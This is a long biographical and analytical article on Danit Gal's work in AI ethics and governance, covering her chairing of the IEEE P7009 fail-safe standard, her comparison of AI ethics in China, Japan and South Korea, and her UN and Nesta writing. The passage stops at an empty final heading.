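# Danit Gal: a career in AI ethics and governance across East Asia, Cambridge and the United Nations

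## Study in Beijing, research in Tokyo and a safety standard, to 2019

Danit Gal is a researcher and adviser on technology ethics and governance who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI) and East Asia. She studied at Peking University, advised a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, held a research post at Keio University in Tokyo, worked on AI at the United Nations until the end of 2020 and has been an associate fellow at Cambridge. Her career is of interest mainly because she studied and worked in Chinese, Japanese, Western and UN institutions while governments, companies and professional bodies were drafting their first statements about how AI should behave.

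Such statements are usually called AI ethics principles. A body publishes a list of values that AI should respect, such as human dignity, and the list usually has no legal force. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence issued ethical guidelines of this kind in 2017, and Japan's Cabinet Office issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019. AI governance is a wider term for the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Gal defines it more broadly still. In *From AI Principles to Practice*, a March 2021 collection by Ema, Gal and colleagues, she counts as governance everything that shapes how people perceive, design, use and regulate the technology, including religion and popular culture.

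The circle of people doing this work was small. Arisa Ema, the University of Tokyo researcher who edited the collection, had met the same people at several international meetings, and she describes Gal as "well informed about the West and East contexts of AI". Ema says she chose her authors from among her acquaintances, so the praise comes from a colleague. Most of the other evidence on Gal's early career consists of short institutional biographies. Few are dated and some were not kept up to date, so the dates of several of her posts are approximate.

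### From cyber-terrorism to AI

Gal started out in security, investigating how terrorists use technology, according to BXAI, which ran a summer programme where she spoke in 2018. The work taught her that she really cared about "seeing the bigger picture" of how society and technology shape each other, which she gave as her reason for moving to AI. She advised the students that a technology may work and still not suit the people who adopt it.

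In 2015 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, launched the study *Countering Online Hate Speech*. Iginio Gagliardone wrote it in collaboration with Gal, Thiago Alves and Gabriela Martinez, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *PCMLP and UNESCO publish study on countering online hate speech* (2015). The study covered national and international laws against hate speech and their implications for freedom of expression, but it mainly emphasized social remedies that need no regulation. The University of Oxford's *Danit Gal co-authors UNESCO report on hate speech online* places her at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the internet's effects on society.

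This account of Gal's education before Beijing relies on one profile from PCMLP, Oxford's programme in comparative media law and policy. It describes a "Danit", with no surname, who graduated from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Interdisciplinary Center Herzliya in Israel and specialised in cyber-terrorism and cyber-conflict. This is almost certainly Gal, since the same person co-wrote the UNESCO study and was helping to coordinate a Peking-Oxford-Stanford conference on internet law. The profile has no degree titles or years.

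Gal then went to Peking University as a Yenching Scholar. NYU Shanghai's *Seniors Named Yenching Scholars* describes the programme for the 2018 intake as a fully funded, interdisciplinary master's in China Studies, with about 120 scholars from around the world who spend twelve months in residence. It is unclear when she arrived, but she still held the title on 20 November 2017, the date of an announcement by IEEE, the international engineering association, published in full in Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017). Her later biographies mention the scholarship but not a subject or a completed degree, so whether she took the master's is unconfirmed.

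IEEE listed a second Beijing title for her in that announcement: International Strategic Advisor to the iCenter, Tsinghua University's maker space and engineering training centre. Her biographies repeat the title for years afterwards but never describe what she advised on.

Ema lists Gal as a special guest at the open discussion that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence held during its 2017 annual conference. That November, she moderated a panel at the Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion in Rio de Janeiro, with Peking University as her affiliation. The panel followed a keynote by Nishant Shah of Leuphana University on what inclusion means in human, economic and cultural terms. The respondents came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the German think tank iRights Lab and Amnesty International.

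### Keio and the Pacific Rim project

Gal seems to have moved to Tokyo between late November 2017 and the summer of 2018, when BXAI introduced her as a project assistant professor at Keio. In Japanese universities, "project" in a title marks a fixed-term post tied to a particular piece of research. Keio University Global Research Institute's *KGRI Project Members Introduction Index* lists her field as the social analysis of AI and gives the end of her post as 31 March 2019. If these dates are right, she was there for less than a year and a half.

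She was based at the Cyber Civilization Research Center, one of the institute's projects. The center's founding idea, as described in Keio University Global Research Institute's *Cyber Civilization Research Center*, is that networked intelligence is now more than a useful tool and affects governance, labour, culture and even human nature, so societies need to rethink how they plan and govern. In 2018 the center was led by Jiro Kokuryo, a professor of management information systems and a vice-president of Keio. Its unusually mixed membership included computer scientists such as David Farber and Jun Murai, constitutional lawyers, a health policy specialist and an expert in molecular dynamics. Gal was the only member whose listed field was the social analysis of AI. Her comparison of AI ethics in China, Japan and South Korea, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, originated in this period.

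The centre's later lists show that biographies of this type can be incomplete or out of date. Keio University Global Research Institute still included her name in the 2019 list but gave no post. In 2023, the institute's *Cyber Civilization Research Center (CCRC)* still listed her as a technology adviser to a UN panel, more than two years after she had left the UN.

She also had looser ties to two American universities. Princeton CITP's *Danit Gal* lists her as an affiliate of the Center for Information Technology Policy. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Danit Gal*, from the Cambridge centre where she was an associate fellow, adds an affiliation with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The Princeton affiliation seems to have lasted longer, since OECD's *Danit Gal*, which dates from her time at the UN, lists it but not the Harvard one.

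Princeton and Cambridge both mention a project Gal was then working on, a study of the unanticipated consequences of AI. It was part of "AI for Everyone", a joint effort of Google and the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU), coordinated by Keio. APRU's *AI For Everyone* says the partnership began in December 2018, but this must be an error, because the first workshop took place at Keio on 1 December 2017. A second conference followed in Hong Kong on 1 September 2018. According to APRU, the two events produced twelve research papers.

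In *Bridging the AI divide between sciences and humanities*, Kokuryo, who co-chaired the project, later described what the team learned in fourteen months. Members from nine countries and territories had discussed AI's opacity, its effect on social divisions, privacy and criminal misuse. The most sensitive disagreements were cultural and political. Societies with different histories disagreed about how to regard machines that appear to have minds, if having a mind is the core of being human. Kokuryo thinks their answers also affect how far people accept state control of data. He warns that imposing Western views of humanity and the free market breeds distrust. Gal's writing on East Asia addresses much the same problem, though no evidence shows whether either influenced the other.

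It is doubtful that her own study was ever published. An open-access book from the project came out on 28 January 2020. APRU announced it a few days later, crediting Kokuryo, Catharina Maracke and Toby Walsh without listing individual chapters. No biography of Gal mentions a publication on unanticipated consequences.

### A standard for machines that fail

Gal's longest commitment in these years was to IEEE's Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, launched in 2016. The initiative produced a book-length statement of principles, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and inspired the P7000 series of technical standards, meant to turn ethical concerns into things engineers can build and test. Gal chaired the working group for one of these standards, P7009, on fail-safe design. Within the initiative, she chaired the Outreach Committee, according to Princeton CITP, and later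 sat on the executive committee.

An IEEE standard begins with a form proposing the project. The form for P7009, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), was submitted on 5 May 2017 and approved on 15 June. It listed Gal as chair, with no vice-chair, and estimated about thirty active participants. After approval, a project goes through recruitment, drafting, a ballot, final approval and maintenance. The members are volunteers, and anyone with an interest may join. P7009's members voted as individuals, while some other IEEE projects give the votes to companies. The chair of such a group cannot dictate the text and has to keep people meeting and get them to agree on wording.

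The problem they took on is easy to state. A machine that keeps running after something has gone wrong can hurt people, and its operators need clear technical criteria for stopping it. Fail-safe design means building a system so that, when it fails, it moves to a state that limits the harm. In practice the designer has to:

1. list the ways the system can fail and the harm each could do;
2. choose, for each failure, a state in which the system does least damage;
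3. build monitors that notice the failure early enough;
4. fix the point at which the system abandons its task, and give it a way to reach the safer state with whatever parts still work;
5. cause the failures on purpose, and check that all this happens.

A badly designed delivery drone would carry on with its last command if it lost its radio link. A well-designed one expects a regular signal from its operator and treats the link as lost after, say, two seconds of silence. It can't safely switch off, as a lawnmower could, because it would fall on anyone underneath. Instead, it hovers for a few seconds in case the signal returns. If it doesn't, the drone climbs above the rooftops and flies home by satellite positioning. If the positioning has failed too, or the battery is too low to get home, it descends slowly where it is, which needs the fewest working parts. Testers then cut the link repeatedly,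 in wind and with a low battery, to check that the sequence works.

The 2017 plan went beyond a list of good practices to include procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving systems that performed poorly. A buyer or regulator could have used the ratings to compare two drones, which general safety principles do not allow. The plan was also ambitious for a field in which, according to the form, no other standard had a similar scope.

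IEEE expected a draft ready for ballot in December 2018 and a final submission in October 2019. The ballot did not open until November 2023 and closed in March 2024, according to Wallace's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Ken Wallace chaired the group by then. The biography that the World Governments Summit used for Gal lists her as chair while she was at Keio, and the OECD's lists her as vice-chair by the time she worked at the UN. The handover therefore happened by the end of 2020, though its exact date is unknown, and the group did not reach a vote while she led it. Carnegie Council's *Danit Gal*, written after she had left the UN, still lists her as vice-chair.

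She is also sixth of eight authors on the group's own account of its progress, *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021), presented at a software reliability conference in October 2021. One university repository lists her as "Danit, G.", so a search for her surname misses the paper. Farrell and colleagues trace failures to three causes: stresses in the environment where a system operates, the system's inadequate model of that environment, and worn components. The second sets autonomous machines apart, since a machine can misjudge its surroundings even when every part works. They give two example uses, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one, and list issues still under discussion four years after the project began.

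Towards the end, the group relied heavily on published research. Wallace describes an "evidence base" that members used when reviewing drafts. It contained 263 sources in December 2022 and 322 by June 2023. He cautions that a listed source did not necessarily influence the text.

The board approved the standard, IEEE 7009-2024, on 20 May 2024, and IEEE published it on 5 July (IEEE, 2024). It runs to 45 pages, is free to read and remains in force. Wallace calls it a requirement-based framework for designing fail-safe systems. Its published scope is worded almost as it was in 2017 and still offers a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developers, users and regulators, but it no longer includes the promised scale from weak to strong or any mention of certification (IEEE, 2024). Outsiders cannot tell how much of the final text dates from Gal's time as chair, because working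 groups publish under IEEE's name and the drafting went on for years after she stepped down.

The same group has since started an extension, P7009.1, which IEEE approved as a project on 12 November 2024. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), it will cover how to intervene when a system in operation starts to behave abnormally. The extension was still unfinished in June 2026. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the 2024 standard and lists P7009.1 as forthcoming.

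## Her comparison of AI ethics in China, Japan and South Korea, 2019–2020

Gal's main academic work on the region compares how people in China, Japan and South Korea think about AI and robots. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) asks whether each country treats these machines as tools or as partners, and how that affects its approach to AI ethics. She dated the draft 7 June 2019 and gave Keio as her affiliation, although her post there had ended about two months earlier. Oxford University Press published it in July 2020 as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. The account below is based on Gal's abstract, the handbook's index and a 2020 summary by Victoria Heath of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit, so much of Gal's reasoning is reported second-hand.

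Gal places the countries along a tool-partner spectrum. At the tool end, people treat a machine as an instrument that they own and command, while at the partner end they treat it as a companion with some standing of its own. The difference affects what an ethics code has to cover. If a care robot is a tool, the code only needs to cover what the robot's makers and users owe to other people, but it may also have to cover what people owe the robot if the robot is a partner.

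Gal places each country on the spectrum based on its policies and ethical principles, its academic thought and local practices, and its popular culture. She gives each one a range, and she thinks all three countries are still moving along the spectrum.

### South Korea and the question of whom to obey

Gal puts South Korea in the tool range because its policies rank people clearly above machines and because Koreans seem to prefer robots with a practical function. The country has had a Robot Ethics Charter since 2007. In April 2018 the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, issued guidelines based on a revised version of the charter. These make users responsible for regulating their own use, providers for assessing the harm their products may do to society, and developers for removing bias. The guidelines also call for AI and robots without "antisocial" characteristics,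 a term Gal later applies to the whole region.

Her Korean evidence includes a code of ethics that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading science university, issued in 2018 after protests over its role in developing autonomous weapons. The code's third principle requires AI to follow both explicit and implicit human intention. According to a note, when several people are involved, the AI should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship.

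If an elderly woman asks her care robot to call a taxi and the son she lives with tells it to keep her at home, then under KAIST's note the robot has to decide which of them ranks higher. It may well rank the son higher, even though the mother is the one in its care. Gal objects that such a rule could reinforce existing power structures and discriminatory practices. The rule also conflicts with the NIA guidelines, under which developers are expected to eliminate social bias.

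Gal's objection to KAIST's rule seems right, because rank and closeness are poor guides to whether an order is fair. The rule does have some merit, since a machine with several users needs some way to settle conflicting orders, and a hospital would reasonably want its robot to obey a doctor over a visitor.

In the Korean television dramas Gal examines, by contrast, AI and robots are often family members, friends or lovers. The handbook's index lists seven Korean titles, among them *I'm Not a Robot* and *Borg Mom*. According to Heath, some Koreans worry that people who rely on social robots will lose basic ethical values and think less of human relationships. This worry helps to explain why the NIA warned against antisocial machines.

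### China's split between policy and culture

China also falls in the tool range, mainly because of what its government and companies say. At a government-run event in 2019, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called for sharing "Chinese wisdom" on AI ethics with the world, including the government's twelve core socialist values. A national textbook on engineering ethics puts responsibility before freedom, obligation before rights and the group before the individual. An ethics committee under Chen Xiaoping was drafting national guidelines, and Gal saw signs that the committee had noticed the problem of tools designed to be desirable partners.

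Some Chinese academics want to go much further. Zeng Yi's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles call for respect, empathy and altruism between humans and machines. They include privacy for AI and a rule that people should not be biased against it, which would make little sense if AI were only a tool. Another writer, Hanniman Huang, proposes treating AI and robots as a new species that should eventually become part of human society. Heath relates this to the Chinese Buddhist belief that everything can be cultivated towards enlightenment.

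Gal's example of that belief in practice is Xian'er, a robot monk that engages with Buddhist scriptures and has more than a million followers on social media. Her example of romantic and friendly attachment is XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot modelled on a teenage girl. It has more than 660 million users, and Gal writes that they often see it as a friend or love interest. The user count does not show how many of them felt attached to XiaoIce and how many tried it once out of curiosity.

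### Japan, Society 5.0 and techno-animism

Japan is the only one of the three in the partner range. The government introduced its official vision, Society 5.0, in its 2016 science and technology plan. The name refers to a fifth stage of society, after hunting, farming, industry and information, in which digital systems and the physical world are integrated. AI and robots would anticipate people's needs as well as respond to them. For example, the system might detect that a pensioner's fridge was nearly empty and send groceries without an order. Heath compares this to online advertising, which also pushes things at people before they ask.

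The Cabinet Office's 2019 principles lean somewhat towards treating AI as a tool. They warn against depending too much on AI and insist on human dignity. But they also call for a living environment based on AI, which might require redesigning Japan's social systems and even changing individual character. Gal concludes that the principles are moving towards treating AI as a tool, while Japanese society "actively seeks and creates partner-like AI and robots".

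Much of her evidence for this comes from fiction, consumer products and religion. The comics *Astro Boy* (1952) and *Doraemon* (1969) introduced generations of Japanese readers to friendly robots and inspired some readers to become developers. SoftBank marketed its humanoid robot Pepper as a friend, sibling, potential love interest and caretaker, and Pepper has also been used as a Buddhist priest. Some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held religious rites for it when it broke down.

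Gal attributes the Aibo rites to animism. In Shinto, spirits can dwell in objects as well as in living things. In Japanese Buddhism, objects also belong to the natural world and have the character of the Buddha. Techno-animism extends such beliefs to machines. The term is one of Gal's keywords, but she did not coin it. The bibliography of *Global AI Ethics* (2019) includes an earlier journal article called "Techno-animism in Japan". Techno-animism does not require believing that a robot is alive. In Japanese robotics, a machine can acquire *kokoro*, a mind or heart, through repeated interaction with people without having *inochi*, or life.

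Japan's robot funerals may have explanations besides religion. In a 2018 study listed in C4eJournal's annotated reading list for the handbook, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson agrees that Buddhist tradition justifies the funerals but adds that they bring new business to Japan's religious service industries. A funeral for an Aibo may therefore reflect belief, affection for a pet or a temple's need for income, and Gal's placement of Japan depends partly on how much these funerals reflect belief.

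### The Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox

In all three countries, companies sell machines that look, talk or behave like people, though officials call them tools. Gal calls this the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox. Even where a policy puts humans above machines, the humanlike design encourages users to treat the machine as a partner, and many do.

Her second concern is female objectification. Designers often give these tools the body, voice or personality of a young woman and the job of serving and pleasing their owner. The owner then has something resembling a woman that he can buy, command and switch off. Gal classes both problems as "antisocial" development. This extends the NIA's term beyond its original use, since it can now apply to a polite, popular and functional product that damages how people relate to each other.

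The clearest case is Gatebox, a Japanese home assistant from the company Vinclu. Its function is ordinary, but it appears as a hologram of a young woman called Hikari Azuma, whom the company presents as a virtual wife. The paradox is that a household appliance becomes a romantic partner. Making that partner a woman who exists to look after her owner is objectification. Gatebox's popularity stems from loneliness in Japan, and a wife who never disagrees or leaves may make it easier to go without human company. This last point is an inference from Gal's categories, and she offers no evidence that Gatebox owners withdraw from other people.

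Gal calls Gatebox a "rare edge case of intentional tool anthropomorphizing and female objectification". It is intentional in that Vinclu openly sells it as a partner, so buyers know what they are getting. XiaoIce's makers developed it for entertainment, and users can become attached to it without having sought attachment. Gatebox is the easier example to follow, but XiaoIce has hundreds of millions of users and is probably the more serious problem.

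More recent experiments help show which harms to worry about. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to different versions of the same chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed and showed warmth. People rated it as more human than the plainest version and sent it more messages, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts were practically the same for both versions.

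This gives companies a reason to make their tools seem human, since people use them more when they do. It also suggests that dependence may be a bigger danger than misplaced trust. But the conversations lasted only a few minutes and covered everyday subjects such as food, so they can't show what happens to someone who talks to a virtual wife every evening for a year.

### What the placements can and cannot support

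Gal is more convincing about the tensions within each country than about how the three compare. In South Korea and China, official documents treat AI as a tool while popular culture explores partnership, and Gal places both countries in the tool range. Japan's official documents are also moving towards the tool end, yet she places Japan in the partner range. That placement is justified only if partnership is much stronger in Japanese culture. Gal does describe the Japanese mix as exceptionally strong, but China has Zeng's principles, a robot monk and XiaoIce, and she lists examples without a common measure for comparing these with Pepper and Aibo.

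Films and television are particularly weak evidence for a national attitude. A drama about a woman who loves a robot shows that writers thought the idea would sell, but not how many viewers would want such a robot or whether they took the story as a warning. American studios have made similar stories. The Oxford handbook itself discusses *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, and few people would put the United States at the partner end because of it. Gal would have needed to examine at least one Western country in the same way to show that the East Asian stories are distinctive.

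Culture is also not independent of policy. The handbook's reading list includes work by M. Kovacic, who in 2018 described how Japanese companies and government bodies deliberately built up a national robot history, including "lineages" of robots. If Kovacic is right, policy partly produced some of the culture that Gal contrasts with it.

Surveys would have let her compare countries directly, and the results so far don't match her ranking well. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* cites a study in which 92 percent of Koreans believed that robots should have social roles, while 53 percent of Americans saw them as tools. This seems to count against placing South Korea in the tool range, although the same Koreans liked the idea of robots as assistants more than the American and Turkish participants did. Perhaps they want a machine that has a place in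 social life and still follows orders, which is hard to place on a single line from tool to partner.

The findings on Japan conflict. Folk, Wu and Heine found that Chinese and Japanese adults were more open than Americans to social chatbots, and that a stronger tendency to see technology as human explained the difference. But PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* notes that participants only imagined these situations. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people talked to a chatbot. Japan and South Korea fell in a group with the United States and Germany that rated it 3.29 out of 5 on average for being humanlike, compared with 3.98 in the six other countries, which included Brazil, India and Nigeria.

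In the second experiment, Japanese participants even trusted one humanlike version less, saw it less as a friend and were less inclined to use it again. That version had the name and informal style but not the warmth. The researchers suggest that people who are used to humanlike machines may be quicker to notice a fake. This does not refute Gal, because each version had only about 100 Japanese users and a text chatbot is very different from a robot dog, but it makes it risky to infer from Aibo and Pepper that Japanese people welcome humanlike AI in general.

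*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) reports that Chinese respondents were more likely than European Americans to seek connection with AI, while the Americans wanted more control over it. This partly supports Gal's view that Chinese society is more interested in partnership than Chinese policy is. The survey did not include Japan or South Korea, so it can't confirm her ranking of the three countries.

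Surveys also show that some people see AI as a rival, an attitude that doesn't fit on her spectrum from tool to partner. When Ghotbi and colleagues asked students at an international university in Japan about AI in 2021, the students ranked unemployment as the top ethical issue. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found similar anxiety about competing with AI for jobs on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

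In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, which cites Gal's chapter, James Wright (2023) argues that the progressive, international language of Japan's AI principles conceals a deeply conservative approach that reproduces inequality and discrimination. He studied official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviewed three experts who had sat on the committees behind the principles. If he is right, a text that promises to protect human dignity is weak evidence of how a government will treat AI, and the policy part of Gal's method needs interviews like his. *An Introduction to Robots and Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* adds that the Korean and Japanese governments both routinely use utopian language about these technologies. Ageing is one of the usual explanations for Japan's enthusiasm, but South Korea's 2019 strategy also presented AI as an answer to problems of ageing, so ageing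 alone cannot explain why the two countries would differ.

Later laws in Japan and South Korea treat AI as something for people to use and control, which mostly follows the direction Gal saw in policy. *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 as part of an effort to become the "world's most AI-friendly country" and support the use of AI as much as possible. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI and to keep people in charge of high-impact systems.

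China has come closest to regulating the paradox. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. Providers would have to remind people that they are talking to a machine, and could not design a service to replace social contact or make users dependent. These last two effects are very close to what Gal meant by antisocial development in her draft six years earlier. But reminders alone may not achieve much. Everyone in the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues knew that they were talking to a chatbot, and almost 68 percent still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. Three quarters rated it as conscious when asked, although hardly anyone mentioned consciousness unprompted.

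## Work at the United Nations and an essay on Chinese AI ethics, 2020

By May 2020 Gal was advising the United Nations on technology as part of the follow-up to the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened this panel of 20 experts in July 2018 to find out how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists several ministers among the members, along with the head of Oxfam GB and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who co-led its secretariat, said in Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023) that it was the first panel of its kind with two chairs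 from outside government.

The panel submitted its report on 10 June 2019. More than 100 states and organisations responded, and Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN Under-Secretary-General, ran the follow-up. His office set up eight online discussion groups, including one on AI. The groups contributed to the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, the plan for international work on digital technology that Guterres presented on 11 June 2020.

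Gal worked in Hochschild's office, which was also preparing the UN's 75th anniversary. Ema and colleagues give her fullest title, "Technology Advisor and AI Lead", and say she held the post until the end of December 2020. The OECD calls her a technology adviser and also says she led the AI work under the Roadmap. Her May 2020 byline describes her as an adviser to the High-level Panel itself, which had finished its work almost a year earlier. These were probably all the same job, renamed after the Roadmap was published. Her starting date is unknown.

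### The Roadmap's plan for AI

In the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Guterres described three problems with how the world was handling AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, although they had a lot to gain from the technology. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, with no common platform to connect them. Many public bodies also lacked the expertise to oversee AI or use it well.

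The Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on global AI cooperation. Its members would include states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would advise him and the wider world on AI that is safe, trustworthy and consistent with human rights, and members could also use it to compare technical standards and ways of checking compliance. It would have no power to make rules, which probably made it easier to propose. Gill told the Carnegie Council that the Secretary-General can start some initiatives on his own authority, while UN treaties are difficult to make.

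Gal later wrote that she had been privileged to "help shape and support" this proposal, but she did not say which parts were hers.

The UN took more than three years to create the AI Advisory Body, which formed in October 2023 with 39 members, almost three years after Gal had left (The Next Web, 2023). Guterres had originally wanted states, companies and other organisations as members, but according to the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, its members took part in a personal capacity. The UN now also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the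 Security Council that the scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Gal worked on the 2020 proposal, but there is no evidence connecting her with anything the UN built afterwards.

### More than 180 sets of principles

Gal explained why she thought such a body was necessary in the foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, a collection of research and news summaries. She counted more than 180 sets of AI ethics principles and called them "largely repetitive". She took this to mean that people already agreed on some key principles and that the hard part was applying them. Organisations kept telling her that they had based their policies on these principles and did not know what to do next.

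She also complained of "ethics washing" and "ethics dumping". Ethics washing usually means making a show of ethics without changing anything, as when a company publishes a list of values but leaves its product the same. Ethics dumping usually means taking a practice that would be unacceptable at home to a country with weaker protections.

Gal was writing to praise the institute, but she criticised its reports for being, like most AI ethics initiatives, written mostly from and for the West. She blamed digital divides, "colonial technology exports" and closed-door conversations. She thought no single organisation could fix this, and she invited readers to join the UN and the institute in building a global cooperation network.

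Her two complaints are in some tension, because if most of the initiatives are Western, the repetition may only mean that similar institutions agree with one another. To show a wider consensus, she needed evidence that people elsewhere had reached the same principles and meant the same things by them. She had already tried to provide some of that evidence for China.

### The Chinese principles of 2019

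In May 2020, the British innovation foundation Nesta published Gal's essay "China's Approach to AI Ethics" in *The AI Powered State*, a collection on AI in Chinese public services. Gal disputed what she called a Western misconception that China lacks debate about AI ethics. She wrote that Chinese principles largely match those of other countries, that the discussions have "unprecedented government support", and that Chinese experts were already exploring how the principles relate to their own culture.

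Her main evidence was three documents, all from May and June 2019.

| Document | Ministry behind it | Drafter | What Gal found distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles | Science and Technology | Beijing Academy of AI | Detailed practical goals, long-term planning and the idea of "optimising symbiosis" |
| Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline (draft) | Industry and Information Technology | China Academy of Information and Communication Technology | Article 10, on ethical reviews and industry supervision |
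| Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | Science and Technology | A national committee of experts | "Human-machine harmony" |

By early 2021, Gal had joined the cooperation network of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. She praised the academy's principles, which cover research, use and governance, for suggesting concrete practices in each.

Gal thought Article 10 of the industry pledge went further than anything comparable abroad. It calls on companies to carry out ethical reviews, write norms of behaviour for their staff and gradually build ways to supervise the industry. AI ethics was still mostly soft law, or rules that courts can't enforce, and she saw the article as a step towards real oversight, provided the pledge took effect.

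It also depended on companies supervising themselves honestly. The facial recognition company Megvii set up an ethics committee to oversee its AI principles and make recommendations to its board. But one listed member says he never joined, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China. MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything. The report also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

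Gal's other examples of debate came from companies and professional bodies. In March 2019, during the Two Sessions, the annual political meetings in Beijing, Baidu sent the government a proposal to share "Chinese wisdom". Tencent, another technology company, submitted one on AI's effects on society. Chen Xiaoping, whose ethics committee was part of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, wanted an entire system, with guidelines and mechanisms to carry them out. His committee was still under discussion when Gal wrote.

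She leaves out a better example. In 2018 Baidu's head, Robin Li, claimed that Chinese people cared less about privacy than others did and would more readily give it up for convenience. MERICS reports that he met intense opposition on social media. The users' anger is stronger evidence of a real debate than a company's proposal to its government.

### Harmony

Gal sees harmony (和) as the one principle that sets China apart. Zeng Yi, who helped draft the Beijing principles, explained it to her in an interview in March 2019, two months before the principles were published. He said that all forms of life should evolve in harmony rather than in competition, and he thought this especially relevant to how people and machines interact.

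Most codes of AI ethics are human-centred and focus mainly on whether a machine serves people. Gal found the Chinese idea of harmony broader because it also covers how people and machines shape each other. In a warehouse, to take an example Gal does not use, a human-centred code might require robots to spare workers heavy lifting. A code based on harmony could also cover whether the workers now have to keep up with the robots, and whether the robots could adapt to them. Gal admits that harmony had not yet gone beyond discussion.

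Her claim that harmony as an ethical idea is unique to China is too strong. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, discusses the philosopher Li Chenyang, who sees many parallels between Chinese harmony and that of the Greek thinker Heraclitus, who also thought harmony involved opposing forces. Di Toro finds a similar idea in the work of Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian who wants humans and intelligent machines to cooperate. However, harmony's repeated appearance in Chinese government documents on AI does seem distinctive.

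It is harder to establish what officials mean by harmony. Li Chenyang distinguishes it from agreement and says it needs "creative tension". He follows Confucius, who said that a noble person is in harmony with others without conforming to them. In the Nesta collection, Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law at Leiden University, describes a much less tolerant tradition. Under imperial doctrine, harmony was one of the highest goods and people were expected to know their place. In the Communist Party's ideology, he argues, conflict is a sign that someone has made a mistake.

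MERICS suspects that talk of human-machine harmony may be intended to prepare society for more monitoring. This is speculation based on reading the phrase alongside a call for "public opinion guidance" in China's 2017 AI plan, and nothing Zeng told Gal supports it. But Gal presents only the philosophical meaning of "harmony" and does not mention its political one.

### Hospitals, schools, courts and credit scores

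Most of the Nesta essay is about public services. Gal examines several and asks which of their ethical problems are unique to China. She finds very few, though the scale is often much larger in China.

On healthcare, she discusses privacy and bias. China was using AI to improve care for 1.4 billion people, which required huge amounts of personal data, and leaks had affected tens of millions of patients. Her example of bias is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments. IBM had trained it on Western data, and some of its recommendations did not suit Chinese patients.

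In schools, some systems recorded pupils' facial expressions to judge how they responded to a lesson. Gal expected an amended law on the protection of minors to deal with at least part of this problem. She was also concerned that AI might not narrow the gap between rural and city schools, because rural schools had less of the technology and too few teachers to cover what it couldn't teach. She thought other developing countries would later adopt whatever China was testing, which made China's mistakes a global concern.

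Her most original example is a court AI system that Alibaba had helped to build for handling cases in which Alibaba itself was usually the defendant. If the system wrongly rejects a customer's claim, the customer has to challenge an opaque decision by software that the defendant helped to design. Gal saw a conflict of interest and asked who would answer for such a system's actions. Her byline described her as an adviser to the panel that Alibaba's founder had co-chaired, so she was evidently willing to criticise a company close to her own work.

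Gal's main concern about social credit was that people could not find out how officials calculated their scores, which made mistakes hard to appeal. She called the scores "largely voluntary", but the system also includes national blacklists, which people do not choose to join. In the same collection, Dev Lewis distinguishes these blacklists, which impose sanctions on people and companies, from the scores that some cities were trying out.

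### Who the privacy rules bind

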